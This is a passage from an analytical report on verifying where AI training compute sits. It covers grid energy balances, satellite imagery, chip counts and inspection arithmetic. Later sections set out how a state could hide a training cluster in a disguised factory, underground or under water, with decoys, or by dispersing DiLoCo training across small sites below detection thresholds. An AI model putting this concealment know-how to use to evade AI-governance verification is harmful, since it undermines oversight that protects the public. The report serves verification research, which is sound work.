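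Parshall tried the balance on the campus network of the California Institute of Technology. The remainder typically varied by 4 to 5 kW, so a 26 kW jump was five to seven times the usual noise. However, ordinary equipment produced a jump nearly as large, 19 to 24 kW, about once a day. The campus has meters that report every second. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a utility's line, where more than a thousand customers' meters might report only every 15 minutes or every hour.

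Parshall also added the recorded training jobs to real grid recordings and used a detector to look for their rhythm. The detector found the jobs in nearly every hour with some wiring arrangements but often missed them with others. It was set to allow about one false alarm a day on each line. That rate would be a serious problem at national scale, because the United States has around 200,000 such lines and monitoring them all would produce about six million false alarms a month.

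The best practical example is British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, an average of 97 MW. Parshall estimates that the theft took place at 3,000 to 4,800 sites, each using 20 to 32 kW for lighting, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, set up 9,116 measurement points to compare the electricity supplied on each line with what customers' smart meters recorded, and it credits the smart-meter programme with cutting theft by more than 80%.

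Little of that success came from the energy balance. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro only introduced the balance across its lines in 2015. Most of the early reduction came from the smart meters and from analysis of individual meters and transformers. British Columbia's experience therefore shows that a utility can find hidden loads of this size, but not that line-by-line balancing is the best way to do it.

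### How many inspections it would take

An energy balance detects only power that nobody is billed for. If a 16-chip site shares a meter with a much larger business, its power is billed and the balance shows no discrepancy. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice the extra load unless the host used at least five times as much power as the site, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States.

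A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of Grok 4's, would need about 131 such sites to finish in two years. Inspectors don't have to find all of them, because one is enough to expose the run. If they visit k of N possible hosts at random, and S of those hosts have a hidden site, then:

- Chance of missing every site ≈ (1 − k ÷ N)^S
- Visits needed for a 95% chance of finding one = N × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ S))

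For 131 sites among 235,000 hosts, the calculation is:

235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 131)) ≈ 5,300 visits

Inspectors making about 2,650 visits a year for two years would cover 2.3% of the hosts. On average they would find three of the 131 sites, with about a one-in-twenty chance of finding none. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace-safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

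Splitting a larger run among more sites makes it easier to catch. The table gives Parshall's figures for 16-chip sites.

| Operations in the run | Hidden sites | Visits a year if every visit to a hidden site succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

The utility's screening could fail too. A simple test for a lasting rise in monthly electricity use missed 17 to 26% of sites added to hosts below the five-times limit. Those hosts would have to go back on the list, which would nearly double the number of visits. If half the visits also failed, the 10²⁶ run would require about 10,000 visits a year. A large country with an inspectorate could still manage that, but the programme would no longer be small.

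### Why the meters have to be trusted

The main limit on all these methods is that someone has to supply honest readings. Parshall confines the conclusions to a domestic case in which the government can trust both the grid's measurements and the customers' meters. Kimpson and colleagues assume in both of their studies that the operator can't falsify the meter.

Meter data also makes the inspections manageable. Without it, inspectors might have to choose from all 5.9 million American commercial buildings. The same formula would then require about 67,000 visits a year instead of 2,650, even if every owner let the inspectors in.

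An energy balance can expose one dishonest customer, because that customer's meter no longer agrees with the utility's. It offers little protection against a state that controls the utility, since the state could alter both sets of readings to match. Foreign inspectors could avoid this problem by using their own meters at declared data centers, but those meters wouldn't reveal an undeclared data center.

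China has the means to search its own grid. In 2021 its planning agency ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use as part of a ban on cryptocurrency mining, and the state grid company in Sichuan identified 26 projects for closure. In Jiangsu, regulators found 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, using network traffic rather than power data. The search was incomplete even with the state's full support. Parshall cites University of Cambridge figures in which China's share of global bitcoin mining was 22.3% in September 2021, up from almost none in August. If the government were hiding its own cluster, the same utilities would be helping to hide it.

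### What outsiders could measure

A foreign observer without access to the utility's meters could try to measure the grid's frequency. Generators on the same alternating-current grid turn nearly in step, so a sensor at a wall socket can record disturbances that start far away. The sensor has to be on the same grid as the cluster, because a direct-current link between grids doesn't pass the frequency on.

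A rough calculation shows how faint the signal might be. If a site's chips draw 700 MW and their power drops by 30% once a second, the load swings by about 200 MW. In a simplified grid where all the generators move together:

Frequency swing ≈ (grid frequency × power swing) ÷ (4π × inertia constant × grid capacity × swings per second)

The inertia constant is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply the grid's full capacity. For a 50 Hz grid with 500 GW of running generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the calculated swing is about 0.0004 Hz. That is one five-hundredth of the largest swing in Ko and Zhu's simulation, which had seven sites on a much smaller grid and an unstable oscillation that amplified their effect.

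An observer could average hours of readings to detect a steady oscillation, but a drifting one would be harder to detect. Other machines also draw power in pulses, and one sensor couldn't locate the source. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* treats the locations of large AI data centers as known, which is reasonable for a grid operator but not for a foreign observer. No one seems to have published an attempt to detect an AI cluster on another country's grid this way, so it is unknown whether it would work.

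Intelligence services could instead try to obtain the utility's own records. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include human intelligence or interviews and two include cyber or signals intelligence. Only one includes geophysical measurement of signals such as vibration and magnetic fields. A year of readings from one substation would show a site's average load and how steady it was, with far less uncertainty than an estimate from cooling equipment. The readings might not show whether the site was training, because control rooms usually collect them only every few seconds.

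Stolen records could also be more trustworthy than those a state publishes, since it has less reason to falsify the figures it uses to run its own grid. It isn't publicly known whether any intelligence service has such records for Chinese data centers.

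## Who makes the estimates

Anyone who can't get a utility's records has to rely mostly on satellite images, which only a few companies sell. Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus sell sharp optical images, and SatVu sells thermal ones. Planet operates more than 200 satellites, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

An estimate of a site's power starts with a satellite picture, which an operator takes either for its archive or because a customer ordered it. Resellers such as SkyWatch and SkyFi offer pictures from several operators in one place. Epoch AI mostly uses SkyWatch. An analyst counts the fans in the picture, uses a model to estimate the site's power from that count, and publishes the result, which news sites repeat.

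### How prices decide which sites get watched

The Federation of American Scientists says recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Buying one image a month of each of the 96 data centers in Epoch AI's database would mean 1,152 images a year, which would cost about $580,000 at $500 each or $3.5 million at $3,000 each. Imaging all of China once at high resolution would cost about $144 million, so it makes sense to spend the money on known sites.

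Archive images are easier to get than new ones, but they show only what someone else chose to photograph. The Federation finds archives best suited to tracking construction. A finished building changes little between images, so there is less reason to keep buying them. Huawei's first building at Horinger started running at some point in a 107-day gap between two images. An image from the middle of that gap would have roughly halved the uncertainty about the date.

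### The main analysts

| Analyst | What it covers | What the public can see | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 96 data centers, mostly American | Estimates, timelines, annotated images and methods | Mostly philanthropic grants |
| SemiAnalysis | Over 5,000 facilities outside China and over 1,000 inside | Articles with selected figures | Subscribers, including investors |
| Federation of American Scientists | Case studies of Ajman and Colossus 1 | The full study, with coordinates and image dates | A fellowship from GovAI, a research centre |
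| SynMax | Nearly 600 American projects | Articles with selected examples | Customers, including investors |
| Strider and SCSP | 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers | Totals and case studies | Strider's customers and SCSP's donors |

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with little more than a dozen sites, and *AI Data Centers* listed 75 in August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December the database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. At that share, the world would have about 217 H100e for every 100 in the database, with a 90% interval of 127 to 333.

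The database's coverage is much thinner in China, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. It also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Its great strength is that anyone can redo the arithmetic. For example, readers can notice the suspiciously high ratio of computing to power at VNET's Ulanqab campus only because Epoch AI publishes both numbers.

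SemiAnalysis has much more detail on China. The paid model that Everlyn and colleagues introduced in September 2026 gives each facility's capacity by quarter through 2032 and names the tenant of each building, which Epoch AI often has to guess. Outsiders can compare the totals for GDS and VNET with those companies' reports to shareholders, but they have no similar way to check the figures for ByteDance, which is private.

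The Federation's study covers only two sites but is the easiest to check. Most of its images come from Google Earth or the free Copernicus service, so a reader can look up the same place on the same date. SynMax's forecasts have dates, so readers can later check whether they were right, but the company chooses which ones to publish.

Strider and SCSP worked from Chinese-language documents instead of satellite images. They looked for sites that authoritative Chinese sources described as "intelligence computing" or "supercomputing" centers and that had a Chinese owner and a public announcement before March 2025. Readers have to email Strider to see the sources. The headline total of 750 EFLOPS is also easy to misread:

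- It adds 101 announced data centers to 106 operating ones, and counts phased projects at their full planned size.
- It mixes 16-bit and 32-bit figures, because the documents often don't state which they use.
- The report gives the number of sites behind the total as 184 in one place and 170 in another, while its own breakdown adds up to 168.

The operating sites with a known capacity average about 3.7 EFLOPS. If those are 16-bit operations, the average site is equivalent to about 3,800 H100s, which need under 6 MW. The list is therefore a good source of leads, but it doesn't reliably show where the frontier clusters are.

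### When several estimates agree

These groups use one another's work. The Federation's study used Epoch AI's annotated images of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI based its default peak PUE of 1.4 partly on a SemiAnalysis article.

Averaging two estimates helps much less when they share sources. If both have the same typical error, then:

Error of the average = error of one estimate × √((1 + correlation) ÷ 2)

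Suppose two estimates are each within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, as Epoch AI expects of its own. If their errors are independent, their average (taken on a logarithmic scale) is within a factor of about 1.27 of the truth 80% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that factor is about 1.38, hardly better than one estimate alone. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but two analysts who misidentify the same cooler in the same Airbus image will make the same mistake.

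Commercial incentives are another reason for caution. Everlyn and colleagues' article is also an advertisement, and sales benefit if the Chinese market looks large and badly understood. Strider and SCSP advise companies to track Chinese "statecraft tactics in close to real-time", and Strider sells a similar service. SynMax gets more attention for reporting that a project is late than that it is on time. Nonprofits also benefit from publicity, and a gigawatt campus is more newsworthy than a half-empty data hall.

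None of this shows that the figures are wrong. Investors who lose money on bad data can cancel their subscriptions, so SemiAnalysis and SynMax have a strong reason to be accurate. The incentives matter most for figures that nobody outside the company can test.

### Losing access to images and documents

Image sellers can also cut off analysts' access. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and in March Planet began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days. In April it withheld all images of the conflict region from 9 March onwards until the war ended, according to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*.

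Planet told customers that the US government had asked every imagery provider to withhold the images voluntarily, Columbia Journalism Review reports. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* describes a "managed distribution" system under which Planet still releases some images case by case. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* says Vantor also had controls, which can limit who orders new images or buys old ones. Both companies said when the first limits began that no government had ordered them.

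The space-policy expert Victoria Samson says in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this appears to be the first restriction on such a large region. A crisis over Taiwan would be an obvious occasion for a similar request covering China, when outsiders would badly want to know what was being built there. Analysts would probably still have the European Sentinel-2, but its images are too coarse for counting fans. Airbus is also European, but it might choose to cooperate with the request.

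China restricts access to documents that analysts use alongside satellite images. In 2023, the academic database CNKI and the financial-data company Wind limited foreign customers' access to some records. Local governments could also stop publishing environmental filings.

### What governments add

An intelligence service can get sharper images than a Vantor customer can. In August 2019, President Trump posted a photograph of an Iranian launch site that outside analysts attributed to an American spy satellite. The photograph's resolution was about 10 cm or finer. At 10 cm, a 5.5-metre cooling-tower fan is 55 pixels wide, compared with 18 at about 30 cm, so a one-pixel error in its diameter changes the calculated area by about 4% instead of 11%.

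Sharper images still don't show which chips are inside a data center, and the chips matter far more than the fan diameter. A purchase order, an intercepted message or an employee willing to talk could identify them. Governments can also compel companies to answer. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. It wants a law requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

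Governments buy commercial images too. The Spokesman-Review notes that Planet and Vantor both have US federal contracts, and Planet says defence and intelligence is the fastest-growing part of its business. These contracts help explain why a voluntary request from the US government has so much influence.

US policy documents have begun to call for this kind of intelligence, mostly in general terms. Researchers at the think tank IAPS note that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects". In December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) says the committee must analyse adversaries' AI developments and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. DefenseScoop (2025) lists the infrastructure for running AI at scale among the subjects the committee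 would have to study, and Lawfare says the committee must also forecast AI development and assess adversaries' trajectories.

None of these descriptions mentions an order to count foreign data centers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) doesn't describe one in any of the bill's eleven AI sections either. The closest section would require an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the government licensed an export of AI technology.

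The same report is far more specific about China's plans for space near the Moon, where the committee asks for an assessment of current intelligence collection, a plan to improve it and the funding needed each year for five years. The classified annex could contain an equivalent order on AI data centers. ChinaTalk hopes that the government secretly has a credible estimate of China's computing, but no public document shows whether it does.

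### Counting China's chips from two directions

In 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates of the computing available to Chinese companies, neither of which started from buildings. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply of chips:

| Source of computing | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
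| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first and third rows are the most reliable because they rest largely on company reports and Epoch AI's sales data. The smuggling figure is much less certain. Zakaria raised the median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single alleged plot worth $2.6 billion.

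Nick Corvino estimated demand instead, by asking how many chips China would need for its known AI work. ChinaTalk says the two didn't share their numbers until both had finished. Corvino's calculation has three steps:

- Inference: 237,000 H100e running continuously ÷ 55% utilisation ≈ 431,000
- Training: 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 available hours per chip ≈ 128,000
- Total stock: about 558,000 ÷ 20% of all chips in use ≈ 2.8 million

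The two totals are almost identical, but this is weaker support than it looks because the 20% in the last step comes from conversations and a range that other people proposed. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has bought that are doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, since the first two steps allow for them. The number actually working is about 237,000 for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training:

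271,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million

If 10 to 30% of chips are in use, the range becomes 0.9 to 2.7 million. The fairest comparison is then with the chips China has bought or made, excluding those it rents abroad. These are Zakaria's first three rows, which total about 1.8 million. The estimates still agree within their large errors, though not to the nearest hundred thousand.

A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a third figure, from a Chinese government speech, of 1,590 EFLOPS of AI computing in China at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, which is a guess. The three rough methods suggest that there were between one and two million H100 equivalents inside China around the start of 2026.

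A total like this is useful for checking sums of individual Chinese sites. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei add up to 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the 1.8 million. Its database includes other Chinese sites, and China has acquired more chips since Zakaria's count, but most of the country's AI computing is probably in places that Epoch AI hasn't measured.

The total is also consistent with most of China's data-center capacity being used for something other than AI. At the Ascend 910C's energy efficiency, 1.8 million H100e would need about 3.7 GW of IT power, roughly 15% of the capacity SemiAnalysis counts.

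## Concealment and dispersal

Outside analysts haven't measured most of China's AI computing, even though its owners mostly make no effort to hide it. A state that did try to hide it could make their work much harder. Every method of concealment uses up money, time or computing power, and each leaves different evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have barely investigated active concealment, so the estimates are rough.

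### Ordinary data centers and factories

The least disruptive way to conceal a training cluster is to leave the building in plain view and hide only its purpose. A state could put the cluster on a campus that it describes as a commercial cloud site. The developer would lose almost no efficiency because it would keep the usual cooling, maintenance and fast internal network. In China, the campus would be one of more than 1,000 data centers.

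This works well against satellites and electricity statistics, but much less well against an agreement that lets inspectors into every large data center, because the campus would already be on their list. The remaining evidence is chip deliveries, staff and the pattern that training produces in the site's metered power use.

A state that expected such inspections would have a reason to use a building that nobody thinks is a data center. An old factory already has walls, a roof and a grid connection. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider it easier to disguise a data center as an industrial building than to build one underground or under water. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, nobody would notice the staff, and there is little construction to see.

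xAI reused a factory openly when it put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux plant in Memphis. There were no earthworks for a data hall to give it away, but xAI soon needed gas turbines, new substations and a great deal of cooling equipment outside. A smaller cluster could get by with less.

The host site's power use limits how large a disguised cluster can be. Under Parshall's rule, a site must use at least five times as much power as the cluster to mask it. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 MW, and around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask a cluster of that size. They are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters and chip factories, all of which governments document heavily. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw 150 to 200 MW, so the host would need to use 750 to 1,000 MW, as much as a very large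 aluminium smelter.

A state could instead close a factory and give the factory's entire electricity supply to the cluster. The factory would then stop producing goods and receiving raw materials. The state could falsify production figures, but it would be harder to fake deliveries that satellites can observe.

### Underground

Teague and colleagues also think a mine or an excavated cavity would be easier than the seabed, mainly because technicians could reach the hardware. The state could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering and generate power off the grid.

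Excavating a cavern for a large cluster would be conspicuous on an empty hillside but easy to overlook at a working mine. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the computers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s would fit into about 20,000 square metres. A cavern of that area and 6 metres high would mean removing 120,000 cubic metres of rock, not counting tunnels and electrical rooms. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so this would make around 9,000 lorry loads.

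Heat is a bigger problem. Such a cluster needs about 207 MW in total, and rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb that much. In one year the site would release enough heat to warm 0.15 cubic kilometres of rock by 20 °C. Removing the heat with air that warms by 10 °C would take over 16,000 cubic metres of air a second, many times the ventilation of a large mine. River water that warms by 5 °C would need a flow of only 10 cubic metres a second, but would come out as a warm plume. Evaporative cooling would take much less air but would need cooling towers or large vents at the surface.

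Iran built its Fordow uranium-enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Western intelligence services had followed the project for years before their governments announced it in 2009. Enrichment centrifuges use very little electricity compared with a large training cluster, so Fordow had far less heat to get rid of.

### Under water

Teague and colleagues find that maintenance is the main obstacle to running a cluster on the seabed. Seawater makes cooling easy, and submarine cables already carry far more power than a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need. But technicians on land routinely unplug and reseat network connectors or clean dust off optical fibres, and nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule until a ship brings it up.

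Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would have 47 interruptions a day. Many of these would need only a restart, but the operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment to work around the rest.

The best evidence that underwater servers can be reliable comes from Microsoft's Project Natick, which kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years. Fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But Natick's capsule used only 240 kW and had no AI chips. Its dry nitrogen atmosphere reduces corrosion but not the optical faults that disrupt large training clusters. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A cluster of 150 to 200 MW would be at least 65 times the size of the underwater data center off Shanghai, which was running at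 2.3 MW in May 2026.

Outsiders would have trouble finding such a cluster once it was running. In most open coastal water, its heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of its transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 km away, so outsiders would usually have to place them inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequency.

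Construction would be much more visible. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle large power cables. A small group of known companies operates these ships, which broadcast their positions. The capsules would have to come from yards that can build large pressure vessels, and satellites can watch those yards. A state that finished the work before monitoring began would avoid detection during construction, but repair ships repeatedly returning to the same patch of sea could still reveal the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed makes sense only for an operator that values secrecy far above cost.

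### Decoys and manipulated images

A decoy can make a rival overestimate a programme or waste its inspections, though it doesn't hide a real cluster. An empty data center costs perhaps a tenth as much as an equipped one, judging by the budgets for Jinko Power's center in Zhongwei and VNET's campus in Ulanqab.

A convincing decoy would also have to use power. Running 100 MW of heaters for a year at Hohhot's electricity price would cost about 315 million yuan ($47 million), which a government could easily afford. Faking the delivery of tens of thousands of chips would be harder, and a single inspection would expose an empty hall. Decoys are therefore most useful to a state that doesn't allow inspections.

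Doctoring images is less practical than covering equipment, because the state doesn't control foreign satellites. It could publish false pictures or spread them on social media, but an analyst can order an image of the same place from a second satellite operator. Chinese operators already put substations under roofs for reasons other than concealment. Cooling equipment is harder to cover because its fans need open air, so a roof over them would need large openings.

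### How distant sites can train one model

Dispersal avoids the need for a large hidden building. In ordinary training, the groups of chips pool their corrections after every step, which takes extremely fast links. A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets distant sites exchange updates only occasionally:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
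2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site then works out how far its parameters have moved and sends that change.
4. A coordinating computer combines the changes into one update, and every site continues from the updated model.

Sites that exchange updates every 20 steps need a twentieth of the average bandwidth of sites that exchange them every step. They can also compress the updates about 150-fold with little loss. For Llama 3.1, each update would shrink from 810 gigabytes to about 5, which would take around seven minutes to send at 100 megabits a second, a speed available in many homes.

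Google has shown that the approach works at moderate size. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In the accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on benchmarks as models trained the usual way.

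In Google's version, the coordinator doesn't wait for every site. If one site drops out, the others carry on, and it can rejoin later. Sites can also use different generations of chips. Both features make enforcement harder, because closing one hidden site wouldn't stop the run, and a developer could add old chips that no registry covers.

### What dispersal costs

Copies of a model that train separately diverge. When the coordinator averages their changes, some of the work cancels out, and more is lost as the number of sites grows. Small sites also limit the model's size, because each one, or each small group of them, has to hold a whole copy in its chips' memory. The developer therefore has to train a smaller model than it would like on far more text than is efficient.

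In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate the total cost. The table shows runs of about two years on sites below the 16-H100 limit in the institute's draft agreement, with links of 100 megabits a second. The last column compares the number of chips with the number at a single site that runs the same type of chip at 40% of its top speed.

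| Operations in the run | Hidden sites | Hardware cost | Chips needed, compared with one site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | About 1.3 times |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | About 3 times |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | About 7 times |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | About 38 times |

The model from the last run would be only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

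These estimates are least certain for the largest runs, which matter most here. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of Grok 4's. Parshall changed how the simulator treats drifting copies, assumed links ten times faster, and estimated that 10²⁶ operations would need only 298 sites under the same memory limit. The estimates for a run of that size therefore differ about 16-fold.

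### A few larger sites

Dispersal is far easier when each site is bigger. Parshall estimates that 12 sites of 2,048 H100s each could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, twice Grok 4's, in two years. If splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency, ten sites would be enough. At the 16-chip limit, the same run would need almost 34,000 sites.

Each of the 12 sites would draw about 3.3 MW, well below the 10 MW needed to detect a data center reliably by satellite. The sites would be easier to find through electricity records. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power to hide one of them.

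The two-year schedule is essential to this result. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

Longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

At today's growth rates, the longest worthwhile training run is about four and a half months, because a longer one would lose to a run that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. That limit rises to two years only under an agreement that slows progress sharply. To finish in four and a half months, the developer would need about 5.4 times as many chips. Spread over 12 sites, that is roughly 11,000 chips and 18 MW per site, which puts every site back above the limit for satellite detection.

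Companies may also split training across sites for reasons other than secrecy. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across 23 American sites, chosen because nearby gas plants have spare capacity. The sites would exchange corrections to the model after every training step through 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Each link would carry 6 petabits a second, about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would add less than 1% to construction costs and at most 5% to training time.

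Splitting a training run across sites of several hundred megawatts would not conceal it, because each site would be easy to see. It would, however, allow a training run larger than any single campus could support. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because long links between sites add points of failure, complicate permits and rule out training methods that need more communication.

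Epoch AI is more sceptical about training over the ordinary internet. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, it finds the method technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that decentralised developers will gather enough chips this decade. Getting enough chips would be less of an obstacle for a state, which could redirect those it already has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Parshall's figures suggest that detectability depends on how much time the developer has as well as on the training method.

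### China's long-distance computing network

China has built a network that seems well suited to dispersing computation across sites. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) reports that the network lets distant computing centers work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single center. Gizmodo attributes the figure to the project's director, Liu Yunjie, citing the state-run Science and Technology Daily.

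An official account supports the network's size but not the 98% figure. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), which the Chinese Academy of Engineering republished, quotes Liu and describes a research testbed with 55,000 km of optical links across 40 cities. In a test, the network moved 72 terabytes of telescope data in 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits a second. The article says the traditional internet would have taken 699 days, which implies a connection of under 10 megabits a second, slower than many home connections.

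Liu also said that a model with 100 billion parameters needs over 500,000 rounds of training, and that each takes about 16 seconds on the network. At 16 bits per parameter, one set of corrections for such a model is 200 gigabytes, which takes exactly 16 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second. The 16-second figure looks like it was calculated from the transmission speed rather than measured in a real training run.

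It is also hard to combine with 98% efficiency. If the chips waited 16 seconds in every round, they would have to calculate for about 13 minutes per round to lose only 2% of their time, and 500,000 rounds would take more than 12 years. The sites could waste less time by sending updates while they calculate, or by sending them less often. With DiLoCo, 100 gigabits a second would be plenty, so the network could probably support split training even if the 98% figure is wrong.

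*Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends large-scale cooperation between computing centers to overcome shortages at single sites. Chinese developers with chips scattered across several cities would want this cooperation even if they had nothing to hide, so the network isn't evidence of concealment.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

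Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, without deliberate concealment, outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Nobody has tested this judgement against a state that was trying to hide a cluster.

The upper figure is only about 9% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which is small by current standards. But at 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s could still do about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in four and a half months, nearly twice what xAI used for Grok 4.

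Chip records provide a separate limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, because a million chips is ten times the size of the largest site they worry about. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and the owner may be the state itself.

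Dispersal makes chip records more useful, because a developer must buy extra chips to make up for the lost efficiency. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, which would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations by about half. New chips could report their rough location, but most chips already in use can't. Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to help much, since the updates sent between sites are small and almost all traffic is encrypted.

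Suppliers and staff are another source of evidence, because a cluster needs people to make and install its transformers and cooling equipment and to keep its computers running. If each person who knows about the cluster has a 1% chance a year of telling an outsider, a secret shared by 20 people has about a one-in-three chance of getting out within two years, and one shared by 500 would almost certainly get out. The 1% rate is only illustrative, since people are less likely to talk if they would face prison for it.

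Rahman expects a dispersed run to need a substantial workforce to install and maintain hundreds of sites, while Parshall calculates that one or two full-time technicians could handle the repairs at 130 small sites. Parshall adds that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something odd. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, because a foreign programme has trouble reaching or protecting people inside a state project.

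### Is secrecy worth the delay?

Hiding a cluster takes time, and a developer that loses time falls behind its competitors. At the growth rates Rahman uses, better chips and software and rising budgets together multiply a leading developer's effective training compute by about 14 each year, so a project that opened six months late would be behind by a factor of nearly four. A company competing for customers would therefore prefer to build quickly in the open, as xAI did in Memphis. This is a good reason to think most large AI sites are visible.

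It is much less reassuring about the few sites that matter most. A government might accept a long delay if it wanted a model for military use, feared sabotage or had promised not to build one. Parshall gives a simple condition for when a rational developer would cheat:

Chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a developer thinks the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it thinks the gain is nine times as large as the penalty, it will cheat unless the chance is at least 90%. Detection therefore has to be better when a government believes a secret model would be more valuable.

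An agreement that slows AI development also reduces the disadvantage of working in secret. Under the slower growth Rahman assumes for such an agreement, capability would grow about 1.6-fold a year, so a six-month delay would leave a hidden project only about 22% behind. The project would also have two years to finish a training run, long enough to use a dozen sites too small for satellites to find reliably. Satellite monitoring is therefore likely to miss more under a strict agreement than it does today, unless chip records and inspections cover the smaller sites.
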